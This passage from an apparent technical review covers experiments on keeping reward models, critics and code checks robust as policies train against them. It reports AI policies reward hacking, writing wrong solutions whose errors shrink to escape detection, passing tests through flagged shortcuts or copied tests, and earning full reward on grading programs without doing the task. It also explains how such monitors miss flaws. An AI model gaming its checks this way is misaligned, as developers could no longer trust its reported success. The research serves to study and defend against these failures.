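| Plausible word changes suggested by a language model | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| Inserted sentence | 2.3% | 0.03% |

Hardening was least effective against plausible word changes, the only type of attack in the table that the combined training had left out, though it raised the average number of steps these attacks took from 49 to 83. This row is the most relevant to a policy, because language models mostly write plausible text and seldom produce misspellings or random words. Tamber and colleagues also found that tests with a smaller search budget made the models look much more robust than they were.

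They then trained policies on the scores of ordinary and hardened reward models. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model used as the judge, preferred the policy trained with the hardened model in about 46% of comparisons and the one trained with the ordinary model in 39–43%, with the rest tied. The policies trained with hardened models also stayed closer to their starting behaviour. These gains are modest, and the judge was itself a learned critic. Neither they nor Bukharin and colleagues counted the flaws that the critics missed, so a longer period of improvement is only indirect evidence that the policies wrote fewer of them.

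In both experiments, the critic was hardened and then frozen before the policy's training began, so the policy could still find changes that the attacks had not covered. Continuing the adversarial training while the policy trains might close this gap, but *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) identifies instability as the main difficulty, because the policy must learn from a reward that keeps changing.

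*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) keeps the reward model and adds penalties that change over time. In experiments on clinical counselling and creative writing, policies trained on the reward model alone kept scoring higher even as answer quality began to fall. Quality improved for much longer when the penalties were added, and the final policies did better than the best ones trained on the reward model alone.

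## Retraining the critic as the policy changes

Hardening a critic before training begins protects it only against flaws that someone has already produced. In *critic retraining*, the developer keeps updating the critic on fresh outputs from the changing policy, so a flaw that one version missed becomes a training example for the next. However, the policy may start producing new flaws as fast as the critic learns to catch the old ones.

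### How a round works

In each round, the developer trains the critic on outputs from earlier rounds, labelled for correctness, then freezes it and trains the policy against it. After training the policy, the developer samples its outputs, labels them the same way and adds them to the critic's training data. Freezing the critic keeps the policy's target from changing during the round, as it would with continuous updates. The labels have to come from outside the critic, because a critic that labelled its own training data would reinforce its blind spots.

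The older outputs have to stay in the data because a trained policy stops producing the flaws that the critic catches. Suppose that 60% of a policy's patches are correct at the start, 30% have obvious flaws, 7% have flaws of kind A and 3% have flaws of kind B. The first critic catches only the obvious flaws. In each round, the policy restarts from its original weights and trains until the critic rejects none of its patches.

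| | Correct | Obvious flaws | Kind A | Kind B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 7% | 3% |
| After round 1 | 86% | 0% | 10% | 4% |
| After round 2, old outputs kept | 95% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| After round 2, old outputs dropped | 65% | 32% | 0% | 3% |

The outputs from round 1 contain no obvious flaws, so a critic retrained only on those outputs may learn to catch kind A but forget how to catch the obvious flaws, which then return. If the policy continued from its round 1 weights instead, the obvious flaws would return more slowly, because the policy would rarely produce them at first. Malware detectors showed similar forgetting in *REPLICANT*, where updates on ordinary apps undid much of their hardening.

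Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, measured the value of old failures while training two models against each other. One model wrote programs, and the other wrote tests to expose their bugs. For each problem, a "mistake book" stored the tests that earlier programs had failed and dropped a test once the programs passed it. When the book held any tests for a problem, those tests determined half of the program-writing model's reward.

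Without the book, the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter program writer on three coding benchmarks fell from 56.95 to 55.78. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to forgetting, because the model reintroduced bugs it had already fixed. The effect is small, and one of the three scores rose slightly. The forgetting was also in the policy, while the test writer did almost as well without the book.

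### Why the order of moves matters

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) analysed this kind of contest mathematically in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. In their *prover-verifier game*, the critic (the verifier) has to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, while the policy (the prover) tries to make it answer yes, whatever the correct answer is.

In one task, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier learned to check that spot. If the image had no plus, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier checked it and answered no. The verifier could therefore use the messages without trusting the prover.

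Anil and colleagues proved that the order in which the two sides choose their strategies determines whether the game leads to a reliable check. Suppose the verifier chooses first, before it sees the question, and allows for the prover's best response. At every equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy, the prover can then convince the verifier of any true answer but no false one. If the prover chooses first, the verifier can adapt to its strategy, so the prover does best by sending messages that reveal nothing. If both choose at once, a reliable check is one possible equilibrium, but the verifier may also end up ignoring the prover.

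Retraining the critic only approximates the order that works. The developer fixes the critic before the policy responds, but the critic has learned from the policy's past responses, not from the best response the policy could make next. More rounds of retraining can narrow this gap by giving the critic more of the policy's responses to learn from. The proofs also describe the equilibria but don't guarantee that training will reach them. Anil and colleagues showed convergence only for a very simple game, and only from a starting point near the equilibrium.

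### OpenAI's experiment with sneaky solutions

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried the approach at OpenAI with language models from the GPT-4 family, in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They used school mathematics problems with known answers, half for training the critic and half for training the policy. The policy earned reward for solutions that the critic rated as convincing, but they had to be correct when it played a "helpful" role and wrong when it played a "sneaky" one.

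Let *s* be the critic's score for a solution, minus the average score of the solutions the policy wrote for the same problem in the same role. The reward was

*s*, if *s* is positive and the solution suits the role

−*s*, if *s* is positive and the solution does not suit the role

−1, if *s* is zero or negative

A solution suits the helpful role if it is correct and the sneaky role if it is wrong. Every solution with a below-average score earned −1, whether or not it suited the role, so the policy had to write convincing solutions to avoid that penalty.

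Kirchner and colleagues restarted both the policy and the critic from their original weights in every round. They trained the critic on the same number of solutions each time, drawn from the starting policy and the policies of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and wrong ones. Only the mix of solutions changed, so any improvement in the critic had to come from the new examples.

In the early rounds, the sneaky policy's wrong solutions eventually scored at least as high as the helpful policy's correct ones, but it needed more training steps to get there in each new round. The two roles shared one set of weights, so learning one role might have slowed the other. To rule this out, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate policies only to fool the critics, using three different rewards. These policies also needed more steps against later critics.

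The wrong solutions that got through became subtler. An early one discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" and the seller's motives. A later one, about the cost of paint, was well organised and easy to follow, but it gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so its answer was four gallons instead of three.

Kirchner and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade small portions of each wrong solution. Over the rounds, the average portion became sounder while the worst stayed as bad as before, so the errors had shrunk to a small part of the solution. This is a form of concealment, but the experiment made it likely by rewarding the sneaky policy only for wrong answers.

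The evidence that people also found the later flaws harder to spot is weak. In a pilot study, ten contractors with a minute per solution judged the sneaky policy's work less accurately in later rounds. But they saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue alone could explain the decline. Kirchner and colleagues warn that practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

In the main human study, which was larger, 75 contractors judged randomly assigned solutions from different rounds, with 45 seconds for each. The study covered only the helpful policy, and contractors judged its solutions from later rounds faster and more accurately. The evidence that this training makes honest work easier to check is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes errors harder for people to find.

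### How large the critic should be

Kirchner and colleagues measured each critic's size by the computing used for its initial training, relative to the policy's. The training worked similarly for critics between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the policy's size, though larger critics were harder to fool. After the initial round, no attack on a critic a hundredth of the policy's size succeeded within 8,000 steps. Two of the three attacks on a critic a thousandth of the policy's size kept succeeding until round 4.

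With a critic a ten-thousandth of the policy's size, training became unstable and the policy wrote poor solutions that were hard to follow. A critic as large as the policy did not become harder to fool over the rounds, and the policy's solutions were often correct but hard to check. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a policy can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a critic that closely resembles it, though they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. If resemblance is the problem, retraining the critic may help less in arrangements like OpenAI's code reviewer, which shares a model with the agent whose code it reviews.

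### When the critic learns the writer's style

A small change to the policy's reward disrupted the steady progress. The new reward gave the critic's score to solutions that suited the policy's role and a fixed penalty to all others. The number of steps the sneaky policy needed then fell between rounds 1 and 3, and began to rise only from round 5.

Kirchner and colleagues think the helpful and sneaky roles had developed different styles. Most helpful solutions were correct and most sneaky ones were wrong, so the critic could predict correctness from style without finding any errors. To test this, they trained a very small model to tell the two roles apart. It could do so throughout training under the new reward, but under the original reward it succeeded only in the early rounds and did little better than chance by the last one.

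If a developer uses a dedicated attacker to supply flawed examples, the critic may learn to recognise the attacker's writing and then miss the same flaw in an ordinary policy's work. Similarly, when Anderson and colleagues retrained a malware classifier, it may have learned to spot traces of the software used to edit the malware.

### Retraining a reward model on its own failures

Rewarding one role for wrong answers tests the critic. In ordinary RLHF, the policy has a single role and is trained to earn the highest score. Kirchner and colleagues also tested this case by rewarding a policy with the critic's score alone.

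In each round, the researchers trained the policy until its accuracy fell below 20%, so the early critics failed as rewards. They then added correct and wrong solutions from every stage of the round to the critic's training data and began the next round. The collapse generally came later with each round, for critics from 0.01% to 100% of the policy's size, though progress was uneven for the 0.1% critic. Critics between 0.3% and 1% of the policy's size benefited most. With the larger critics in that range, the policy eventually trained for 8,000 steps without its accuracy collapsing.

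This is encouraging evidence that repeated retraining can keep a reward useful for longer, and here the policy was free to improve its score by solving the problems. But the measure is crude, because a policy can produce many more missed flaws long before its accuracy falls below 20%, and Kirchner and colleagues did not count these flaws. When they attacked the retrained critics with their other two rewards, the critics had become harder to fool in only some cases. In the pilot study, people were also no better at judging the policy's solutions after three rounds.

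The experiment had an answer key, but ordinary RLHF relies on people's judgments, which are wrong about some of the outputs that matter most. Košťál and Jureček's malware experiments showed that wrong labels can make retraining do more harm than good. A developer who retrains a critic on a policy's most convincing outputs should expect more wrong labels than usual, because those outputs are the hardest for people to judge.

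### Separating solving from explaining

The helpful policy in OpenAI's main experiment became more accurate over the rounds, but it remained much less accurate than a policy trained only to get the right answer. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives their accuracies as 60% and 80%, respectively. The solutions from the policy trained only for correctness became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. Kirchner and colleagues suggested using one model to find the answer and another to explain it.

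Kim and Lee tested this idea with a solver that they first trained only for correct answers and then froze. A second model, the translator, rewrote each solution in a form that the critic could check, keeping the solver's answer even if it was wrong. In a sneaky role, the translator instead argued for a wrong answer. They gave it the correct answer so that it could avoid that one. They trained the critic on explanations from both roles and all rounds so far, weighting each round twice as much as the one before.

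| System | Accuracy on school mathematics |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of test problems, so the system lost almost no accuracy. The sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the critic in the second round than in the first.

The comparison may exaggerate the ordinary game's disadvantage, because the policy in that game had to write a checkable proof without first reasoning privately about the problem. Kim and Lee say this may be another main cause of the gap. They report only two rounds, used the older Llama 2 model and did not test whether people found the explanations easier to check. Because the tasks are separate, the explanation also may not reflect how the solver reached its answer. To review a patch, though, the critic mainly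 has to judge whether the code is correct, and a good explanation could help even if it does not describe how the model wrote the code.

### Attackers and code reviewers trained together

The most detailed experiment on code is in *Peer Pressure*, a 2026 paper from Amazon Web Services. Pahwa, Ge and colleagues trained attacking policies to write patches with hidden security weaknesses, and critics to find them.

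Each task started with a patch that added a useful feature to a real application. The attacker edited this patch either to introduce one weakness of a specified type or to make a harmless change of similar size. The attacker could earn reward only if the patch built, passed the application's tests and still added the feature. A prepared exploit also had to work against a flawed patch and fail against a harmless one. Running the exploit in an isolated copy of the application labeled each patch as flawed or harmless without relying on either model.

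The attacker's reward for a valid patch was

1 − *q*

where *q* is the average probability that four critics assigned to the correct label. If the critics gave a flawed patch probabilities of 0.35, 0.28, 0.44 and 0.21 of being flawed, *q* would be 0.32 and the attacker would earn 0.68. The same formula applied to harmless patches, so the attacker also earned reward for sound work that the critics wrongly flagged. This gave the critics difficult examples of both kinds and made it costly for them to flag everything.

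Pahwa and colleagues kept four attackers and four critics, each a small set of extra weights added to the same 7-billion-parameter model. In each of 1,000 rounds, two attackers worked on the same task against the frozen critics, and the researchers trained them by comparing their rewards. Two critics then learned from a stored patch. Every 50 rounds, the researchers replaced the weakest model on each side with a variant of stronger ones, giving extra credit to models that behaved differently from the rest. Without the replacement and extra credit, 5 of 12 training runs collapsed, compared with 1 of 12 with them.

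Both sides improved against fixed opponents. The attackers' evasion rate (here, the share of confirmed weaknesses that the critic accepted) rose from 0.19 to 0.37 against the initial critic. The critics' balanced accuracy against the initial attacker rose from 62% to 89%. But the attackers' evasion rate against the current critics stayed near 0.14, with no significant trend over the 1,000 rounds.

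The paper describes the attacker behind the rise to 0.37 in two different ways, as part of the joint training and as trained against a critic that never changed. Either description supports the conclusion that a frozen critic misses more as the attacker improves, but the rise would measure the effect of training against that particular critic only if the second is correct.

### How far the critic's skill carried over

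Pahwa and colleagues trained on Grimoire, a bookmark manager written in TypeScript. They tested the best single critic on new tasks in Grimoire and on four other applications, written in three other languages. The table gives balanced accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

| Critic | Training application | Unseen applications |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 61.4% | 55.9% |
| Trained on known vulnerabilities | 74.0% | 59.3% |
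| One critic trained with one attacker | 81.0% | 61.4% |
| Majority vote of four such critics | 83.2% | 62.2% |
| One critic from the population of four | 87.0% | 64.8% |

When the attacker stayed frozen, the critic reached 60.8% on the unseen applications, 1.5 points better than with training on known vulnerabilities alone. When the attackers kept changing, the gain was 5.5 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from new attacks rather than from more training on the same kind.

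Pahwa and colleagues tested whether the population helped only by providing several critics. They trained four separate pairs of attacker and critic and took a majority vote of the four critics' verdicts. The ensemble scored 0.8 points higher than a single pair on unseen applications. One critic from the population scored another 2.6 points higher than the ensemble and took a quarter of the compute to run, so facing more varied attackers during training helped more than adding votes afterwards.

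The drop from 87.0% to 64.8% shows how much of the critic's skill was specific to the training application. The critic had done more than memorize particular files, because its accuracy fell by only 1.6 points on held-out parts of Grimoire. Training on six more applications and five more types of weakness raised its score on unseen applications to 67.6%. A critic that keeps up with a policy in one codebase may therefore still be weak in another.

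The critic may also have relied partly on shortcuts. A simple classifier that used features such as the size of a patch and the number of safety checks it added or removed reached 57.9% on unseen applications. The critic did better, especially at correctly judging both the flawed and the harmless version of a patch. It did this for 41.0% of pairs, compared with 11.8% for the classifier. Pahwa and colleagues did not work out how much of the critic's accuracy came from the same features.

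After joint training, a separate 9-billion-parameter critic that could search whole repositories found 23 of the 172 known vulnerabilities in VulnGym, Ji and colleagues' benchmark. The same model found 7 without training and 10 after training on known vulnerabilities. In the hardest group, the jointly trained critic found 1 of 31, while the best agent in Ji and colleagues' tests, which used a stronger model, had found 7.

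### Why most alarms would be false

Half of the patches in these tests were flawed, a much higher share than in ordinary development. On the training application, the critic caught 84% of flawed patches and wrongly flagged 10% of sound ones. If 5% of changes were flawed, 1,000 changes would give these verdicts:

| | Critic flags | Critic accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed changes | 42 | 8 | 50 |
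| Sound changes | 95 | 855 | 950 |

Only 42 of the 137 flagged changes would be flawed, a precision of 30.7%. If 1% of changes were flawed, precision would fall to 7.8%. On unseen applications, the critic caught 53% of flawed patches at the same false-positive rate, so its precision would be about 22% if 5% of changes were flawed.

Low precision is mainly a problem for the people who read the alarms. For a training reward, the gap between the pass rates of sound and flawed work matters more. On the training application, the critic would accept 90% of sound changes and 16% of flawed ones, which gives the policy a good incentive to write sound code. On unseen applications, it would accept 90% of sound changes and 47% of flawed ones, so the incentive would be much weaker. These rates would change once a policy began to train against the critic.

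### Converging, cycling or keeping pace

If the rounds of retraining converge, the policy writes fewer and fewer flaws that the critic misses. If they cycle, the critic learns to catch new flaws but forgets old ones, and the policy starts writing the old ones again. The policy and the critic may also improve at about the same rate, so that the share of flaws the critic misses barely changes.

A steady evasion rate doesn't show whether the attacker and critic are still learning, because the rate could also be steady if both had stopped. The critic's training reward doesn't show this either. Pahwa and colleagues note that the reward keeps rising when the attacker stalls, so they saved both sides at several points in training and tested the saved critics against the saved attackers.

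| Match | Average evasion rate |
|---|---|
| Later critics against earlier attackers | 0.05 |
| Critics and attackers from the same time | 0.14 |
| Earlier critics against later attackers | 0.38 |

Later critics caught nearly all of the old attacks, so they had not forgotten them. The attackers also got much more past the earlier critics, which suggests they had become stronger in general. Together, these results are good evidence that the two sides kept pace with each other rather than cycling through old strategies. Some attackers were more effective against particular critics than their overall strength would predict, so they may also have specialised to some extent.

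OpenAI's results look more like convergence, because attacks on some critics eventually stopped succeeding within 8,000 steps. But a longer attack might have succeeded, and school mathematics offers less room for new kinds of error than software does. OpenAI's policies also started from scratch in every round, while the attackers in *Peer Pressure* kept what they had learned. In *REPLICANT*, an experienced attacker needed only a few tries to adapt to a new detector. The rising number of steps needed to fool OpenAI's critics may therefore overstate how long a policy that keeps training would take to fool a retrained critic.

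The mistake-book experiment also suggests that the critic should be updated as the policy changes. Over time, the number of tests that exposed new bugs moved closer to the number of old tests that the programs had learned to pass. The programs still improved because the model writing them could earn reward by fixing bugs.

Retraining the critic just enough to hold its miss rate steady may be sufficient for an ordinary policy, which can learn to write fewer flaws. If the critic always misses 14% of flaws and the policy's share of flawed patches falls from 40% to 10%, the share of patches with a missed flaw falls from 5.6% to 1.4%. The attackers in *Peer Pressure* could not improve in this way, because half or more of their tasks required them to write a flaw.

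Each round ends with a policy that has adapted to the latest critic, so a developer who wants to use that critic for final checks should first retrain it on the policy's newest outputs. If the policy then keeps training while the critic stays fixed, the critic becomes outdated again.

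## Checking by running the code

Ensembles, adversarial training and critic retraining depend on someone finding the flaws a critic missed. With code, a developer can find them by running the program instead of asking another critic.

### Ground truth without a learned judgement

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. The comparison is mechanical, so a reassuring comment or a confident explanation cannot affect it. To make sure a test detects the bug, developers run it on the software before and after a *reference fix*, a patch already known to be good. The test should fail before the fix and pass after it. Tests of other features should pass both times. Developers use these to catch patches that break something else.

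Developers can also reproduce a fault, as in *Peer Pressure*, which used a prepared exploit to determine whether each patch was flawed. A working exploit proves that the flaw is real, but the program may still be unsafe if the exploit fails.

When the existing tests are too weak, a reference fix helps developers write better ones. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, audited 4,487 attempts by AI agents that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. A language model listed what each task required, looked for requirements that the patch might violate, and wrote new tests for them. A new test counted against a patch only if

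the task requires the behaviour that the test checks, the reference fix passes the test, and the patch fails it.

The reference fix must pass the test, since otherwise the test could expect the wrong result. The task must also require the behaviour being tested, or the test could fail a patch for differing from the reference fix on a point the task left open. Running the code shows which versions pass, but whether the task required the behaviour is a judgement, which Yao and colleagues gave to a second language model.

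Of the 4,487 attempts, 34.4% failed at least one valid new test. Counting those as failures lowers the share of all attempts that solved their task from 50.6% to 33.2%. One patch wrote values into a list while still reading from it, so it failed when a program assigned a list to itself in reverse order. The benchmark's own tests used only separate lists.

A valid test written for one patch can be run on every other patch for the same task at little extra cost. A cheaper version of the audit examined a random sample of patches in depth and ran the resulting tests on the rest. On three of the benchmarks, it found 72.4% of the wrong patches for 15.4% of the full audit's cost.

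### How often tests accept wrong patches

Weak tests inflate scores in a benchmark and reward the policy for wrong patches in training. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often the latter could happen on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A language model received the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, and tried to write a patch that passed the tests without solving the issue. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the reference fix on the same 6 to 12 inputs and compared the results.

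| Model searching for a wrong patch | Tasks that accepted a patch unlike the reference fix | Tasks where the difference appeared on a case in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, reference fix withheld | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages of three runs. The last column is the stricter measure, because a patch can behave differently from the reference fix and still be a valid solution. A policy in training does not normally have access to the reference fix, so the bottom row is closest to training conditions, though training also allows many more tries. All 49 tasks come from two software projects.

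When Rajan withheld the reference fix, 31% of the patches that passed the tests matched it, so passing was not enough to show that the model had found a wrong patch. In those cases, the model solved the issue while trying not to, perhaps because the real fix was the shortest patch that passed, or because the model had memorized it from its training data.

Rajan also had a language model write tests to block the wrong patches. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 61.9% failed on the correct patch, so using them as a reward would have penalized correct patches. Rajan discarded those tests and used a language model judge to assess whether each remaining test would block the wrong patch it was written for. Running the tests could check 42 of the judge's positive verdicts, and 16 of those were wrong because the wrong patch still passed. In an earlier run that kept the faulty tests, the judge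 rated seven of eight tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed one.

Ordinary agents produce wrong patches less often than a model that is looking for them. Rajan examined 873 successful attempts from the data used to train an open coding agent. In 19.4%, the patch behaved differently from the reference fix on a case the issue described. A language model reviewed these differences and judged 6.9% of the 873 patches wrong. Other model reviews gave figures between 6.4% and 10.5%, and no person checked the labels.

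Two audits that both run the code can still reach very different totals. Rajan reports that Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on DeepSWE, one of the newer benchmarks, while Rajan confirmed only 0.9% as wrong. The audits covered different models and attempts, and Rajan counted a patch only if it differed on a stated requirement and all three model reviews found it wrong. Running two programs shows where they differ, but someone still has to decide which differences are errors.

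### Checking how the policy passed

A patch can also pass the tests because the agent found the published solution instead of working one out. Tests cannot detect this, since the copied patch may be correct. The Qwen team at Alibaba added two checks to its training on software issues (*The Verification Horizon*, 2026).

One is a task-quality judge, a language model that explores each task's software and decides whether the instructions are clear and the tests match them. On tasks that people had labelled, its F1 score was about 91 out of 100 for judging clarity and 81 for judging whether the tests matched the instructions. Training only on approved tasks improved results on two benchmarks and left a third about the same.

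The other is a behaviour monitor, which checks the record of an agent's actions for signs of a shortcut and reduces the reward if it finds any. During training, a reviewing model regularly inspected new attempts, and the team added recurring shortcuts to the monitor's list. The table shows averages over three benchmarks.

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests using a flagged shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
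| Passed the tests with no flagged shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| All attempts that passed the tests | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total in the last row fell by almost eight percentage points. A developer who looked only at the test results would have concluded that the monitor made the policy worse, even though the policy's honest success rate rose by half.

The paper's introduction attributes this result to both checks, but the comparison is between training with and without the monitor. The monitor was also used to classify successes as honest, so if the policy learned a shortcut that the monitor missed, the attempt would count as an honest success. The team updated the monitor to make this less likely, but someone would have to independently examine the successes classified as honest to find out how many were misclassified.

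### A judge that uses the program

Tests can show that a web page's code runs, but not that the page looks right or that its animations work. The Qwen team compared several judges as sources of reward for this kind of task. Policies trained on judges that read the source code or looked at fixed screenshots wrote longer and longer code, which raised their scores without a matching improvement in the pages.

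An interactive judge did not have this problem. A language model planned actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form, and an ordinary program carried them out in a real browser. The judge then scored a recording of the session against a checklist. With this score as the reward, code length stayed stable and the policy scored higher on test tasks.

Code that changes nothing a visitor can see or do leaves the recording the same, so adding it to make a source file look thorough has little effect on the score. This protection is incomplete because the judge also received the source code. The planner also chose all the actions in advance, so a fault that those actions did not reveal could still get through.

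### Can a fixed check last?

The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward function can remain effective as policies become more capable, so developers must keep improving their checks. Its own training partly supports this. Without the monitor, the policy kept passing the tests at a high rate while its honest success rate fell sharply late in training, which means the tests alone were no longer a good guide. However, the team did not report a run with a monitor kept fixed from the start, so the experiment shows that the monitor helped but not that updating it was necessary.

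Rajan's audit supports the claim more directly, because the same tests accepted wrong patches on far more tasks when a newer model did the search. Access to the tests matters as well as capability. In *The Weakest Link* (2026), a policy with only half a billion parameters could see the tests in its prompt and reached a 92.0% pass rate by copying them into its answers.

The best counterevidence comes from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on 250 short programming problems. One was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing a larger set of about 105 per problem. After 400 training steps, Zhang scored both versions on new problems, using test sets of the larger kind. The version trained on the larger sets scored only 0.20 percentage points higher, and the statistical upper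 limit on the gap was 0.75 points.

The weak tests rewarded some wrong programs. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the larger test sets and found that about 48% were actually wrong. Most of the others had failed because of problems in the larger test sets. But wrong programs did not become more common during training, even when Zhang trained the model for twice as long, and the untrained model had already made the same errors. Two other small models gave similar results. This fits the reweighting formula's prediction that a pass-or-fail reward gives wrong programs no advantage over correct ones. These results are weak evidence about a capable agent working on a large codebase, where there are many more ways to be wrong.

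A fixed check can also last longer if developers attack and repair it first. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), Zeng, Zhong and colleagues had a weaker language model attack the programs that grade computer tasks and repair each weakness it found. They then measured how often a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, could earn full reward without doing the task.

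| Version of the grading programs | Success when Opus 5 could not read them | Success when it could |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Moved to a separate environment | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| One round of validated repair | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| Up to 15 rounds of attack and repair | 12.1% | 63.1% |

Repeated repair worked better than a single repair based on attacks collected in advance, because new attacks exposed weaknesses that earlier repairs had missed. The final version also held up fairly well against a stronger model that could not read it. The earlier *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) notes that such a process can repair only the weaknesses its own attacker finds. Neither project trained a policy against the repaired programs, and a policy in training can learn a good deal about a check from its verdicts without reading it.

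The Qwen team's conclusion does not hold for every check. A check that accepts every correct output and no others would never need an update, and a short program can do this for some problems, such as sorting a list. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that an incomplete check tends to miss more as the model searching for its weaknesses improves. How soon this matters depends on how easily the policy can reach those weaknesses.

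The Qwen team also cites Rice's theorem, which proves that no single procedure can correctly answer any non-trivial question about what a program does for every possible program. The theorem does not rule out a correct verdict on a particular patch. It also applies to an updated checker as much as to a fixed one, so it gives no reason to think that updating the checker is the solution.

### What running the code cannot settle

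Running a program shows what it does, so it cannot resolve a disagreement about what the program should do. The Qwen team found a task described only as "do-while loop" whose tests also required support for two unrelated operators, so a correct solution to the task as written would have failed. The reference fix can also be misleading. In 15 of the cases that Rajan's reviewer judged harmless, the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference fix did.

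Tests can also miss flaws that appear only under rare conditions, because a test covers only the inputs somebody chose and most programs accept far too many to try them all. Rajan describes a program that was supposed to draw random samples from any suitable distribution. It was wrong for skewed distributions, but it passed because the tests used only the normal distribution. Many security flaws also appear only under unusual conditions. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that leading agents wrote working but insecure code for about four in ten tasks on one benchmark. Running an exploit can reveal such a flaw, but only if somebody has thought of that exploit.

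A program can also behave correctly on every input and still be poorly designed. For example, a patch may hide the symptom of a bug without removing its cause, or make the code so complicated that the next change is likely to break it. Automated measures of quality are a weak substitute for a reviewer's judgement. When Kadam had models revise their code in response to an analysis program, the program reported fewer problems, but a language model judge rated the code lower for every model tested. Kadam's review of 628 studies also found policies that had learned to write trivial code when their reward came from a single automated measure of quality.

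Finally, much of the work developers want from language models is not code. A program can compare a numerical answer with an answer key, but it cannot run an essay or a prose proof, so developers often grade these with rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes the limits of the two common kinds: developers write fixed rubrics without testing how a policy might exploit them, and rubrics that adapt during training respond only to behaviour the policy has already shown. The choice between freezing and retraining a critic involves the same trade-off, but essays and prose proofs have no reference fix to determine the correct labels.

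### Tests and judges together

Developers now use both tests and judges because they have different weaknesses. The most detailed recent account is Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes how the company trained an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The training included more than 100 million attempts over four weeks.

Reflection checked its software tasks before using them. Each task's tests had to fail before the reference fix and pass after it. One judge then looked for tests that would reject solutions based on a reasonable reading of the instructions, and where practical it wrote and ran an alternative solution to check. Another judge looked for tests that were too weak. It listed the requirements before seeing the hidden tests, so that the tests could not influence the list, and then tried to write incomplete solutions that would pass. Reflection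 discarded any task that failed these checks. For command-line tasks, an adversarial agent also tried to earn full reward with wrong solutions, and Reflection removed every task on which it succeeded.

During training, a judge examined only the patches that passed the tests. If it flagged a patch as exploiting the tests, that patch earned no more than a failed attempt of the same length. Reflection updated the judge's rubrics during the run as the policy found new exploits. The judge could only take reward away, so a patch that failed the tests could not make up for that failure by persuading the judge. In Shum and colleagues' reward, by contrast, a failed attempt could still earn some reward from a critic's score.

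A judge in this position has a difficult task because the tests have already removed the obvious errors. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested language models on 517 records of coding sessions, about half of which contained a deliberate shortcut. GPT-5.2, the best model at the time, had an average F1 score of 45% when it judged each session alone and 63% when it could compare several. Training algorithms already produce several attempts at each task, so a judge could make such comparisons during training. Newer models probably do better, but Reflection gives no error rate for its own judge.

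False alarms also matter more at this stage. Suppose 7% of the patches that pass the tests are wrong, close to Rajan's estimate for one training set, and the judge catches half of them but also flags 5% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 passing patches, it would deny reward to 35 wrong patches and about 47 correct ones, while the other 35 wrong patches would still be rewarded.

Some developers let the judge run the code. For tasks that require a new codebase, the Qwen team used an agent that writes and runs its own tests. Early versions often approved plausible code after only reading it, and some repaired the code before grading it. Better instructions raised the share of cases in which the agent picked the best of up to four codebases from 57.9% to 67.4%, but even more detailed instructions lowered it to 59.6%. Training on about 9,100 attempts the agent approved gave a benchmark score of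 23.5, compared with 21.6 for the same number chosen at random. Training on all 19,050 attempts, without filtering, gave 24.8.
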